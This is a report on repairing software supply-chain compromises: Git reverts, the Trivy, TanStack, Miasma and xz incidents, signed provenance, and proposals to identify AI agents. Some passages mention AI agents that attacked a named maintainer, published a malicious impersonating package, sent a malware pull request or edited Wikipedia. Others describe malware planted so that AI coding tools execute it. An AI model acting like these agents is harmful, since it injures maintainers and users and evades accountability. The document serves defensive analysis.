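Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background, but kept them private because he did not want to start a witch hunt. As a result, the operator has avoided public responsibility for an attack on Shambaugh, who used his real name. Shambaugh wants rules that would make operators traceable. Anthropic similarly withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, which makes its conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

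A project can usually publish an account's name and actions without identifying the person behind it. To name that person, the project needs evidence of who controlled the account at the time. An agent's statement is not enough, because the agent could give the name of a stranger it found online. TomWikiAssist gave a name for its operator when an editor asked. In such a case, asking the named person privately before publishing the name is safer.

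## Repairing code repositories and everything that copied from them

Blocking the account that made a harmful change leaves the change in place. Code is harder to repair than a wiki page because later changes depend on earlier ones and releases copy the code to other people's machines.

### Reverting a commit and rewriting history

A revert leaves the bad commit in the history. To remove it from a branch (one line of development in a repository), a maintainer can rewrite the history. They move the branch back to the commit before the bad one, reapply any good commits that came later, and "force-push" the result, which replaces the branch on the hosting site.

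Git calculates each commit's identifier partly from the identifier of the commit before it. Rewriting a branch to remove a bad commit therefore gives every later commit a new identifier, even if its contents are the same. Everyone who copied the old branch then has a history that doesn't match the new one, and a contributor who merges their old copy may bring the bad commit back.

For this reason, a revert is the better default on a shared branch. Rewriting history makes sense when the content is dangerous to leave available, such as working malware, and it causes the least disruption when nobody has built on the bad commit. People also rewrite history to remove a password committed by mistake, but they still have to replace the password, since others may have copied it.

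### One bad commit, two good ones and a release

Suppose a small library reads settings from files. Commit A is its last clean state. Commit B lets the library also load settings from a web address, but secretly sends the user's passwords to a stranger. A maintainer merges B without noticing the leak. Commit C stores the settings that B's new function fetches, and commit D makes that function time out after ten seconds. C and D are both good changes. The maintainer publishes the result as version 2.4.

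Reverting B alone causes a conflict in Git because D changed lines that B had added. If the maintainer resolves the conflict by deleting the function, C breaks because it still calls that function.

If the maintainer is sure which lines are malicious, they can delete just those lines in a new commit. If not, they can revert D, C and B in that order, write a clean version of the function, and then add C and D again. They can also move the branch back to A and build the same clean version from there, which removes B from the branch but forces everyone else to update their copies.

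None of this changes version 2.4, which users are still installing.

| What needs repair | What the maintainer does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The branch | Removes B's malicious code and keeps C and D working | Other branches and forks that contain B |
| Version 2.4 | Asks the registry to quarantine or delete it | Copies in caches and on users' machines |
| The next release | Builds version 2.5 from the repaired code on a clean machine | Users who pinned 2.4 |
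| Users | Announces which version was bad, when it was available and which passwords to replace | Users who never see the announcement |

The new release needs a higher number than 2.4, because update tools normally move only to higher versions. An announcement that 2.3 was safe helps those who read it, but it doesn't move anyone else off 2.4.

### The order of a full repair

For a real attack, a sensible order is:

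1. Save copies of the affected code, logs and messages.
2. Stop automated builds, releases and updates.
3. Cut off the attacker's access and isolate infected machines.
4. Cancel and replace every credential the attacker could have read.
5. Search every branch, tag and release for the malicious code.
6. Restore the code.
7. Build new releases on clean machines.
8. Tell dependent projects what happened and what they need to do.

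As soon as the maintainers know which version is bad, they should publish a short warning to users. The full announcement has to wait until they know what else the attacker touched.

Saving evidence comes first because the repair may destroy it. After attackers published a malicious version of the security scanner Trivy in March 2026, the clean-up deleted the record of the build that produced it. Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, therefore had to date the attack from a documentation job started by the same event as the build.

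Automation can restart an attack during the repair. In May 2026, attackers planted malicious files in a cache reused by the release job of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the files sat there for eight hours until a maintainer pushed an ordinary change. The push started the release job, which loaded the cache, and within six minutes the malware had published 84 malicious files across 42 packages. A push that reverted the attackers' code would have started the same job.

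Cancelling a stolen token too early can also do damage. The malware from the TanStack attack installed a program that used the stolen GitHub token to contact GitHub once a minute. If GitHub rejected the token, the program deleted the user's home folder. The program stopped after 24 hours, but waiting that long would give the thief more time to use the token. It's safer to switch off the infected machine and then cancel the token from a clean one, which takes only minutes. Anyone who needs files from the infected disk should copy them without starting its operating system, because the program could start checking again.

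Some of these threats may be bluffs. A related worm in June searched GitHub for a phrase warning that cancelling the token would destroy its owner's computer. Likhith (2026), in *Miasma npm Supply Chain Attack*, thought the phrase was meant to scare people out of cancelling the token. That may be right for the June version, but a victim can't tell in the first few minutes whether the threat is real, and switching off the machine causes little disruption.

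### Cleaning up after the Miasma worm

That June worm was Miasma, which steals credentials and uses them to spread. It derives from code that TeamPCP, a criminal group, released in May. In *The Bot That Never Was*, Florescu (2026) describes how it pushed malicious commits to five of his repositories within 49 seconds on the night of 3 June. The commits changed settings files so that the malware would run when somebody opened the project in certain editors or AI coding tools. A maintainer who asked a coding agent to clean up the repository could have set it off. Florescu worked with copies that kept the history without placing the project's files on his disk.

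He had already erased both of his laptops and reinstalled everything in mid-May, after hearing that a similar worm was spreading. But GitHub's logs showed that the attacker had used a token created on 17 January (Florescu, 2026, *Miasma worm, Part 2*). He got new tokens when he reinstalled, but this didn't cancel the old one, so GitHub still accepted it. He suspects that a compromised TanStack package stole it from one of the old systems, but he can't prove it because he erased them.

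The malicious commits on the main branches listed GitHub's own automation as their author. Florescu then found another malicious commit on a second branch of every repository. These listed him as the author, had ordinary messages such as a version update, and had recorded dates as early as November 2023. A repository in a separate organisation that he controlled also had both kinds. If he had searched only for commits attributed to GitHub's automation, he would have found half of the 12. He found the rest by searching every branch for the malware's file.

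On 6 June, Florescu planned to revert the malicious commits visibly, so that others could learn from the attack. Two days later he decided to remove them from the history instead, because a revert would have left the malware available under its old identifier. The malicious commit was the newest on each branch, so removing it deleted no good work. He saved a copy as evidence first, and asked GitHub to delete the commits completely, since people might still reach them through forks.

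The removal took one afternoon, but Florescu had to wait four days to start. GitHub had suspended his account, he believes automatically, and the malware stayed available while he was locked out. GitHub took 105 seconds to disable 73 Microsoft repositories affected by the same worm. Disabling a repository stops people from downloading the malware without locking out the owner, who may be the person most likely to fix it. The site also needs to cancel the owner's tokens and give the owner a quick way to prove who they are.

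### Did Trivy's first clean-up fail?

Trivy's maintainers had to clean up twice. In late February 2026, during the campaign that included hackerbot-claw, attackers stole a powerful token from the project's build pipeline. The maintainers disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced credentials. On 19 March, attackers published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. They also took over trivy-action, which runs Trivy in other projects' pipelines. Users select a version of trivy-action by its tag, a name that points to one commit, and the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version tags to malicious commits.

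Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, accepts in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that its replacement of credentials during the first clean-up "was not fully comprehensive" and that the attackers kept access through credentials that still worked.

The maintainers' advisory, published as GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), is more cautious and describes a different mistake. The team replaced the credentials over a few days instead of all at once, and the advisory says the attackers "could have" used an old token to steal new ones during that time.

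Suppose a thief has token A, which can read a project's stored passwords. If the team replaces password B before cancelling A, the thief can use A to read the new password and will still have it after the team cancels A. Cancelling every old credential before issuing any new ones prevents this, though automated jobs will fail in the meantime.

Proulx first wrote that the team had never replaced the token stolen in February, then corrected this. An automated job that used the token had failed six times in a row between 28 February and 1 March and then recovered, which suggested that somebody had replaced the token. The team is therefore less likely to have forgotten the most obvious credential.

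According to Aqua Security, access that survived the first clean-up made the later release possible. The public reports don't establish whether the team missed a credential or the attackers stole a replacement. Robert criticised Aqua for not explaining how many credentials had stayed valid or why.

The response to the March attack was also incomplete at first. On 22 March, attackers used a stolen password for Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software, to publish two more malicious versions of Trivy. These stayed up for about ten hours, compared with three for version 0.69.4. The malicious build on 19 March had access to Docker Hub credentials, so the attackers may have taken the password then. The maintainers later replaced all the project's credentials. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* (itaysk, 2026), they apologised for failing to protect the software's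 supply chain and for their slow initial response.

Restoring the old versions caused new problems. The maintainers deleted the redirected trivy-action tags, but GitHub wouldn't let them create new ones with the same names because it now treated those tags as permanent. They published replacements with a "v" in front, so users had to change their settings. In a related component, setup-trivy, they restored only one of seven versions, which broke pipelines that used the other six.

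### When a contributor's whole record is suspect

In each of these cases, the maintainers could recognise the malicious code. Repair is much harder when they no longer trust a contributor and have to reconsider everything that person has submitted.

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the Linux kernel's maintainers deliberately flawed changes under false names to study whether reviewers would notice. After more doubtful changes arrived from the university in April 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, proposed reverting 190 commits from its email addresses and said another 68 would need manual review. He planned to remove the commits first and restore the valid ones after checking them again.

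Other maintainers objected that many of the reverts would bring back real bugs, and Kroah-Hartman dropped those. In May, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported on the review of 435 commits, which found that 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing. Programmers had already fixed another 25, and 12 no longer mattered because the code had changed. Nine dated from before the research group existed, and the author of the remaining commit had asked for it to be removed.

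The 39 faulty commits may have been honest mistakes, and without a similar review of other contributors' work, nobody can tell whether 9% is unusual. The review also selected commits by the university's email address, so it missed the deliberately flawed changes, which had come from other addresses. Reviewers had caught or ignored all the invalid changes before they reached the kernel.

The compression software xz is part of most Linux systems. An account called Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years, became a maintainer and, in early 2024, released two versions with a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. Part of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the repository, so reverting commits could not have removed all of it.

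Joey Hess, a longtime Debian programmer, counted at least 750 contributions by Jia Tan and urged Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to return to a release from before the account had gained influence. But other Debian software already relied on newer features, so Debian went back only to version 5.4.5, which still contained much of Jia Tan's work. It labelled this version "5.6.1+really5.4.5" so that computers would install it as an update.

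Lasse Collin, the project's founder, reviewed Jia Tan's work and released a cleaned version two months after the discovery. One of Jia Tan's changes had disabled a security feature by adding a stray full stop. The maintainers of libarchive, another compression project, found that the same account had replaced a function in their code with a less safe one in 2021, and they reverted the change.

### Reverting everything or checking each change

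Reverting all 435 Minnesota commits would have removed 349 correct changes along with the 39 remaining faults, or about nine good changes for every bad one. If checking a commit takes an hour, reviewing them all takes 435 hours, or about 11 hours per fault. The more than 80 programmers who helped with the kernel review could split that work into less than six hours each, but two volunteers would each need more than five full working weeks.

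If nobody has time to review, the maintainers have to decide between leaving all the changes in and removing them all. Let *p* be the share of changes that are harmful, *H* the damage from leaving in a harmful one, and *V* the loss from removing a good one. Removing everything is better when

pH > (1 − p)V

With *p* at 9%, a blanket reversal is justified only if a harmful change does at least about ten times as much damage as removing a good one. A backdoor in software that runs on millions of computers easily meets this test, but an occasional crash in an obscure driver probably doesn't. The formula ignores dependencies between changes, which can make a blanket reversal much more disruptive.

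Review can also miss harmful changes, especially when somebody has tried to hide them. The xz backdoor was hidden in files that looked like test data, which reviewers could not read as ordinary code. A sensible compromise is to remove unreadable files and unexplained changes to build scripts immediately, and to check readable changes one at a time.

Choosing which commits to check is also difficult, because the names on them are easy to fake. Miasma used Florescu's name, and the malicious commit in the TanStack attack listed Claude as its author. Removing every commit with Claude's name on it would discard honest users' work and could still miss the attacker's. The hosting site's record of which credential was used for each push is better evidence.

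An agent's work may also be spread across many projects. Kai Gritun had 23 commits accepted by 22 projects, so if somebody later found one commit to be malicious, most maintainers would have only one to check. That is far less work per project than the kernel review, but somebody would have to notice that the same agent had contributed to all 22 projects and contact them.

### Finding the projects downstream

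Maintainers of a compromised package need to warn its users, who then need to find out whether they installed the bad version. Lock files are the best place to start, but the current one won't list a malicious version that a project installed on Monday and replaced on Tuesday. Likhith recommends checking build logs and programmers' machines as well.

A dependency graph, which maps the packages that each package uses, shows indirect exposure. In the Trivy case, for example, some users had pinned trivy-action to a safe commit from before April 2025, so the redirected tags didn't affect them. But that commit fetched setup-trivy without pinning it, so it could still bring in the malicious version. Unit 42 suggests keeping a software bill of materials (a list of components) for every release, so that a company can search its products without reconstructing each graph.

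Such graphs give maintainers an upper limit on the number of people to warn. Florescu's most popular library had about 2,300 dependent repositories and 371,000 downloads a month. None of those downloads contained Miasma, because his publishing tokens had expired and the worm never reached the npm registry. The people at risk had copied the source code and opened it, and the graph could not show who they were.

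Advisories let software check for bad versions automatically, but the data can be wrong. OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026) correctly describes the malicious Trivy release, 0.69.4, in its text, but its list of affected versions omits that release and includes many old ones up to 0.34.0. The conversion from another database seems to have confused Trivy with trivy-action. A tool that relied on this list alone could miss the malicious release and raise false alarms. The maintainers' own advisory lists 0.69.4 correctly.

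Large organisations may act before they have traced every connection. Only a few projects at the Apache Software Foundation (ASF) used trivy-action, but ASF Infrastructure's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that its staff disabled outside components more broadly, at the risk of breaking other projects' builds.

Investigators also have to search the right dates. The malicious LiteLLM release appeared on 24 March, but Vectra AI reports that 95% of the records of the thieves' data collection (2,085 of 2,188) were from before that date. The likely source was Trivy, which had been stealing credentials since 19 March. A company that searched its logs only for 24 March could have missed most of the theft.

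SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports the security company CloudSEK's estimate that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK reconstructed these numbers from signs of exposure and said they needed independent checking. They are useful for deciding whom to warn, but they don't show how many organisations lost data.

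### What nobody can recall

Maintainers can delete a bad release but not the copies in private repositories, company caches and backups. Trivy's team warned in its advisory that caches might still hold the malicious files it had removed from every public source. A company can reintroduce a bad release months later by restoring a backup or rebuilding an old product.

On programmers' machines, the malicious Trivy release also installed a separate program that kept checking for new instructions. Deleting Trivy would have left that program running.

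Stolen secrets are even harder to deal with, because their owners may not know what the malware took. According to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026), the worm family that includes Miasma was searching 469 places for credentials by September, including AI tool settings. Owners can cancel a stolen token, but they can't undo the theft of a customer database. A single overlooked credential can also lead to another attack. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers used a key nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious package on PyPI.

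Credentials that expire quickly limit this damage, as Florescu's expired npm tokens did, but they don't prevent it entirely. CircleCI's *Reminder* describes a customer whose build ran the malicious version of Trivy. The build had only temporary credentials for the customer's Amazon cloud account, but the thief used them before they expired.

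## What signed provenance proves, and what it does not

Registries increasingly publish provenance attestations, which are signed records of where and how a build service made a file. After an attack, these can help users check whether a package came from the project's own code. An attestation can help expose a release that an attacker uploaded with a stolen password, but it can't show that the code is safe. The malicious TanStack releases of May 2026, for example, had valid attestations.

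### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. A user who knows the right hash can check that a download is intact. But an attacker who replaces a file on a website can often replace the hash shown next to it too.

A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key. If H(m) is the hash of a file m, the signer calculates

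s = Sign(private key, H(m))

and publishes the signature s with the file. A user calculates the hash of their own copy and runs

Verify(public key, H(m), s)

This succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the signature came from the matching private key.

A user who checks a signature has to find out whose key made it, and the signer has to keep the private key safe, perhaps for years. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires signatures made with an older system called PGP (Santos-Grueiro, *A Difference Without a Distinction*, 2026). PyPI, the Python registry, dropped PGP signatures and announced attestations as their replacement (PyPI, 2024).

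### One release, from build to install

The Python library packaging shows how this works. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* gives the publishing details for its version 26.0. A release like this goes through the following steps:

1. The maintainers tell PyPI once which repository and which automated job may publish the package. Here, it is the job publish.yml in the repository pypa/packaging.
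2. When the maintainers start a release, GitHub runs the job and gives it an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of which repository and job it belongs to.
3. The job builds the package file.
4. Sigstore, a public signing service, checks the token and issues a certificate that links a new key to that repository and job. The job signs an attestation containing the file's hash. It needs the key only once, so nobody has to store it.
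5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where anyone can look for signatures that the project did not expect.
6. PyPI checks the job's identity, gives it a short-lived upload credential, and publishes the file with its attestation.
7. An installer calculates the file's hash, checks the signature, and compares the repository and job with the ones it expects.

Trusted publishing is an arrangement between a registry and a build service. It replaces the long-lived tokens that maintainers would otherwise have to manage, as PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025) explains. Sigstore says that PyPI projects using trusted publishing with the standard GitHub job produce attestations by default. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) describes a similar record on npm that links each package to its source repository and build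 instructions.

The installer's check is the least settled part. An attestation is of little use unless someone checks it and knows what it should contain. Python's new lock-file format, pylock.toml, can record each file's expected publisher, so a program can compare that publisher with the registry's record. Without such a program, a person can still notice when an update to the lock file removes the publisher's details.

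### What a valid attestation establishes

If all the checks pass, the user knows the named job in the named repository produced this file and nobody has changed it since. This rules out a file built elsewhere and uploaded under the project's name. Provenance also reveals some attacks on build machines. In an attack on Webmin, a tool for managing servers, the attacker made the build machine use source files that did not match the repository. According to SLSA, a project that sets standards for software supply chains, provenance would have identified the files the machine used.

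Even the source commit named in an attestation may not be the one that went into the package. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found release jobs that edit the source, commit the edit and then publish the package, while the attestation records the commit that started the job. The attestation also loses much of its value if the source is no longer available. When somebody deletes a repository or makes it private, npm warns that it can no longer establish the package's provenance, according to GitHub (2023).

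A valid attestation does not show that the source is harmless. *Kettle* (2026), which describes a way of attesting builds with protected hardware, summarizes this limit as "Attestation proves identity, not intent." If a repository contains a backdoor or uses a malicious dependency, a faithful build will include it too.

Signed provenance also does not show who or what wrote the code. A package built from an agent's commits gets the same kind of attestation as one built from a person's. An agent with its own account and repository could get a valid attestation for malware. The attestation would identify that repository, so an impostor like mlflow-ui could not have shown that it came from the real MLflow project, but this would help only if somebody checked.

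### How TanStack's malware got valid provenance

TanStack's release job already used trusted publishing when an attacker targeted it. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker copied the TanStack Router repository on 10 May 2026 under an unrelated name, which hid it from searches for forks. The next morning, the attacker opened a pull request that claimed to simplify part of the build. GitHub held back the project's ordinary tests until a maintainer approved them, but two other jobs were set to run without approval. One of them ran the attacker's code, which left malicious files in a cache that the release job also used. The attacker then edited the pull request until it changed nothing, closed it and deleted the branch, all within about 40 minutes of opening it.

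When an unrelated merge started the release job at 19:15 UTC that day, the tests failed and the job skipped its publishing step. But the malware from the cache was already running inside the job. It used the job's identity to get its own permission to publish, then uploaded the packages directly to npm. A second merge started the job again, with the same result.

The attestations on these packages were accurate. They contained the correct repository, release job and branch, because the malware had run there. A user who compared them with those of earlier TanStack releases would have seen nothing wrong.

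An outside researcher with the username carlini reported the attack at about 19:50, in an issue with a detailed analysis and a list of 14 affected packages. The postmortem also credits Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity. Kurmi (2026) reports that StepSecurity's AI package analyst detected the attack. TanStack says detection took about 20 minutes, but its own timeline puts the first report 29 minutes after the first round of uploads and 24 minutes after the second.

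By about 21:00, the maintainers had scanned all 295 TanStack packages and found that 42 were affected. They could not remove most of the malicious versions themselves, because npm does not let owners unpublish a package that other packages depend on. They marked the versions as deprecated and had to wait for npm's staff to remove the files. TanStack says the wait added hours during which people could still install them.

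The worm went on to infect more than 170 packages. Grafana Labs was one company affected downstream, and its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the attackers had got into the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

### The dispute over build levels

The SLSA standard grades how well a build service protects the builds it attests. At Build Level 1, the project provides a record of how it built the package. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing the key that signs the record.

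Kurmi described the malicious packages as having valid Level 3 attestations, which would suggest that even a well-isolated build had failed. SLSA (2026) agrees that the signatures were valid but puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. A Level 3 service would have blocked this route by preventing a stranger's job from altering a cache used by the release job.

SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the distinction holds up because the attack depended on the kind of sharing that Level 3 forbids. However, a user who saw only the words "valid provenance" had no easy way to tell how well the build service had isolated its jobs. To reach Level 3 on GitHub, a project also has to rely on a shared release job instead of writing its own, and whoever controls that job can compromise every project that uses it.

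Critics object more to trusted publishing itself. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that some programmers saw both benefits and risks in it. Trusted publishing removes the long-lived token, but anyone who gets into the release job can publish every package tied to that repository. TanStack complained that uploads needed no individual review once the maintainers had set up the connection, and it considered going back to short-lived tokens with a manual review.

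npm's staged publishing now offers a review without giving up trusted publishing. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* explains that maintainers can restrict a release job to submitting versions for approval. Since TanStack's maintainers knew of no release that evening with two new versions of each package, they would have had a good chance of noticing the malicious ones.

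In June 2026, GitHub also stopped less trusted jobs from changing the shared cache and, by default, blocked its standard tool from fetching outsiders' code in the risky kind of job TanStack had used. These changes would probably have stopped the attack earlier, regardless of the attestations. TanStack considered going further and accepting pull requests by invitation only, according to heise's *After cyberattacks*.

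SLSA suggests an alert for any package that appears during a failed release job, which would have caught both rounds within minutes. The alert takes little effort and is worth having, but it works only if the job fails. TanStack acknowledged that it was lucky the malware broke the tests, and that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

### What a missing attestation can reveal

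Provenance is more useful against attackers who steal a publishing token or account. They usually upload from their own machine, so their release may lack the attestation that users expect. Since November 2025, the installer pnpm has had an optional rule that refuses any version with weaker evidence than an earlier version of the same package. The rule treats a trusted publisher as the strongest evidence, followed by provenance alone, then neither.

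Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, reconstructing the releases from public reports. The rule flagged 17 releases, from five of the attacks. One of the five was the March 2026 attack on axios, a popular JavaScript library, in which a thief used the lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions. The rule missed the other seven attacks because those packages had no earlier provenance to compare with.

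In a larger count of 1,654 attacked npm packages, only 17.5% had provenance or a trusted publisher before the attack. Santos-Grueiro's 95% interval is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%, because a few large campaigns account for many of the packages. The rule also flagged none of the 119 malicious versions that attackers published through projects' own trusted publishers, as they did in the TanStack attack.

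The 17 successes may also be hard to repeat. Santos-Grueiro calculates that the attackers could have got 15 of them past the rule by adding evidence, for example by building the malware in their own repository. pnpm checks whether provenance exists, but not whether it comes from the right repository.

Comparing the full identity in each certificate would catch that, but it would flag too many packages, 75.8% of those with at least two such releases, mostly because the identity includes a branch or version tag that changes between releases. When Santos-Grueiro compared everything except the branch or tag, the share fell to 13.9%. This seems a more reasonable setting, although some of those packages' identities also changed for legitimate reasons.

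pnpm's rule also blocks honest releases. It prevented the installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. Fourteen of the 16 popular failures came from a single release, semver 6.3.1, which fixed a security flaw in an older version line. A maintainer had published it by hand in July 2023, after the newer line had begun to carry provenance. Of the 4,516 public repositories found using the rule, 994 make an exception for this one release.

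For axios, the rule blocked a legitimate release as well as a malicious one, because neither had provenance. The maintainers had published version 0.30.3 by hand, and the attacker hijacked the same account to publish 0.30.4. A user who responded to the block on 0.30.3 by exempting all of axios would have let in the malware.

A one-day dependency cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, more than twice as many as the provenance rule. But the rule flagged the five that the cooldown missed, so the two together would have caught all 41. This result is probably optimistic, since Santos-Grueiro had to infer that those five releases lacked provenance.

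A registry can also refuse uploads that use a token, so a stolen token can't be used to publish a release. npm and the Rust registry crates.io let maintainers choose this setting for their packages. It would have stopped the 20 malicious releases in the study that came from a stolen token alone, but none of the 21 that came from a stolen account.

### Which incidents provenance would have changed

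Provenance would have had very different effects on the incidents of recent years.

| Incident | Likely effect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| axios, March 2026 | Prevented for users who check | Earlier releases had stronger evidence |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Possibly prevented | Trusted publishing would have removed the need for the stolen token |
| xz, 2024 | Made harder | Part of the backdoor was missing from the repository |
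| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Investigation shortened | Attestations separated two kinds of malicious release |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Not prevented | The malware ran in the real release job |
| mlflow-ui, July 2026 | Unchanged | A new package has no earlier releases to compare |
| myNetwork, July 2026 | Unchanged | The malware was in a pull request |
| TomWikiAssist, March 2026 | Unchanged | Wikipedia edits do not involve a build |

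It is hard to judge whether signed provenance would have helped in the LiteLLM attack. Earlier LiteLLM releases had no attestations, so the lack of them in the malicious versions was not a warning sign. LiteLLM has since adopted trusted publishing, which doesn't need a long-lived token that could be stolen. The stolen token leaked through Trivy. But if Trivy had run inside a release job with permission to publish, malware in it could have used the job's identity, as the TanStack malware did.

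Requiring every xz release to come from an attested build of the repository would have forced Jia Tan to put the whole backdoor in the repository, where reviewers could see it. Reviewers might still have missed it, since much of it was already there, disguised as test data.

Signed provenance would not have changed the outcome of the three incidents in the table that AI agents caused. It protects what happens between the repository and the user, but these agents changed the source, created a new package or edited a wiki. In the myNetwork case, provenance could even have made things worse, because if the maintainer had merged the agent's pull request and published a release, the malware would have come with a valid attestation from the real project.

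### Narrowing the clean-up

Attestations that fail to stop an attack can still save investigators time. In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package, in two rounds. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the versions in the first round had attestations from the project's own release job. Investigators therefore knew that the malware had entered through the repository or the build, and later traced it to the build cache.

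The second round had no attestations or matching activity in the repository. The attacker had used an old PyPI token, possibly left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. Without attestations and repository activity to check, investigators might have assumed all four versions had the same cause and fixed only the release job, leaving the token usable. Removing old tokens after the switch to trusted publishing would have prevented the second round.

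Provenance can also narrow the search for affected releases. If a maintainer discovers a malicious commit, they can look up the source commit in each attestation and check whether its history includes the bad one. If a build service was compromised, they can list every package it built during the attack. The public log helps because a project can't delete its entries, whereas Trivy's clean-up deleted the record of the malicious build.

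Such a search can miss releases that have no attestations and those whose release job changed the source after the job started. Investigators should therefore use it to choose which releases to examine first, not to declare any release safe.

### Checking a release by rebuilding it

An independent party can also build a package from its public source and compare the result with the published file. This could have exposed the TanStack malware, which was in the packages but not in the branch the release job built from.

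Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, crates.io and the Ruby registry RubyGems. They rebuilt 72.4% of the npm packages with provenance, and 73.2% of those rebuilds matched the published package, ignoring differences in details such as timestamps and documentation. This means that 53% of all the npm packages with provenance were successfully rebuilt and matched, compared with about 27% of those without it.

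Provenance itself explains little of this gap. When Solarin and colleagues ignored the attestations and searched for the source in other ways, they could verify almost as many of the same packages. Using the recorded provenance raised the share verified by at most 3.6 percentage points in any registry. Projects that adopt provenance seem to have generally tidier build processes.

A mismatch between a rebuilt package and the published one is weak evidence of an attack. More than a quarter of the completed rebuilds of npm packages with provenance did not match, usually for ordinary reasons such as a different version of a build tool. A mismatch deserves more attention if the package's earlier releases could be rebuilt without trouble.

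### How many packages use provenance

The share of packages with signed provenance depends on which packages are counted. Solarin and colleagues found attestations for the latest version of only 2.0 to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found provenance in 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, but counted only packages with regular releases. Many packages in a registry have not had a release for years, which lowers the overall share.

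Counting uploads gives more weight to active projects. PyPI reports that 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation and that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing. The share of files uploaded through trusted publishing rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% in October 2025. Total uploads also grew, so the number of these files rose from roughly 24,000 a month to more than 94,000.

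Packages have to use provenance consistently for it to be useful. Of the 188 packages in Santos-Grueiro's samples that had used provenance or attestations in a stable release, 19 later published a stable release without them. Each lapse makes users more likely to ignore the next missing attestation, even though someone with stolen credentials could have published that release.

### Recording who wrote a commit

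An attestation can't show whether an agent wrote the code, so a project that wants to know has to record this when the contributor makes the commit. The Linux kernel's rules ask contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming any AI tool they used. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code. A human therefore remains responsible for every change, however much of it a model wrote.

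A session trace holds much more information, linking a commit to the prompts, replies and edits that produced it. Agent Trace, a draft format that Cursor published in 2026, can connect lines of code to a conversation and a model. A trace could help settle whether an operator asked for a harmful change or the agent exceeded its task. But prompts can contain passwords, private code and personal information, so publishing them all would be reckless. A project could publish only a link or a hash, but outsiders would then depend on the operator to keep the full session.

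An agent can also have its own account and sign its commits with a key, which makes the agent harder to impersonate. The TanStack attacker made a commit under the name "claude" with an invented email address, but could not have added a valid signature from a key they did not have. The signature also stays with the commit when people copy the repository, unlike credentials that identify an agent to a website.

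| Record | Cost | Privacy | How an operator can avoid it | Squashing and later edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure line | A few seconds | Reveals the tool used | Leave out the line | The line may disappear, and it does not show which code the agent wrote |
| Session trace | Storage and special software | May expose prompts and secrets | Withhold or alter the trace | Links and line numbers may stop matching |
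| Signed commit from an agent's account | An account and a protected key | Connects the agent's work across projects | Copy the code into a new commit | The signature does not cover the new commit |

Squashing causes trouble for all three, but a project can reduce the damage by copying disclosure lines into the new commit and linking to the original pull request. Later edits are harder to handle. If an agent writes a function and a person rewrites half of it, neither the disclosure line nor the signature shows who wrote which part.

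For most projects, a required disclosure line is probably the best place to start, because it takes almost no effort and reveals little about the contributor. Session traces make more sense inside a company, which can keep them private and require its staff to use them.

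## Proposals to identify agents and their operators

A signed commit shows which key an agent used, but a maintainer still has to find out whose key it is. Several proposals would make agents identify themselves when they visit a website, open an account or edit a page, and some would link each agent to a person accountable for it. These proposals work well when operators want their agents to be recognised, but an operator who wants to hide, or an agent that decides to deceive people, can get around most of them.

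A complete scheme would need:

- an identifier for the agent, or better still for each run
- a link from the identifier to an accountable operator
- protection against copying
- a way to cancel the identifier
- somebody who checks it and acts on the result.

### An ID for every run

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one agent run. Two runs of the same model can behave very differently if they have different instructions or somebody has hijacked one of them. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as who runs the system and which incidents it has been involved in. If an agent starts other agents, their IDs would link back to its own. In one of the paper's examples, an agent divides a telephone scam among several sub-agents, and investigators follow the links from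 the calls back to the first agent and its user.

A website that receives an agent's ID has to know that nobody changed it in transit, that the named issuer issued it, and that the agent didn't copy it from another agent. Encrypted connections protect the ID from changes in transit, and digital signatures confirm who issued it. To stop another agent from using a copied ID, the issuer has to tie the ID to each thing the agent sends. The website also has to trust the issuer, and cryptography cannot guarantee that the issuer is trustworthy.

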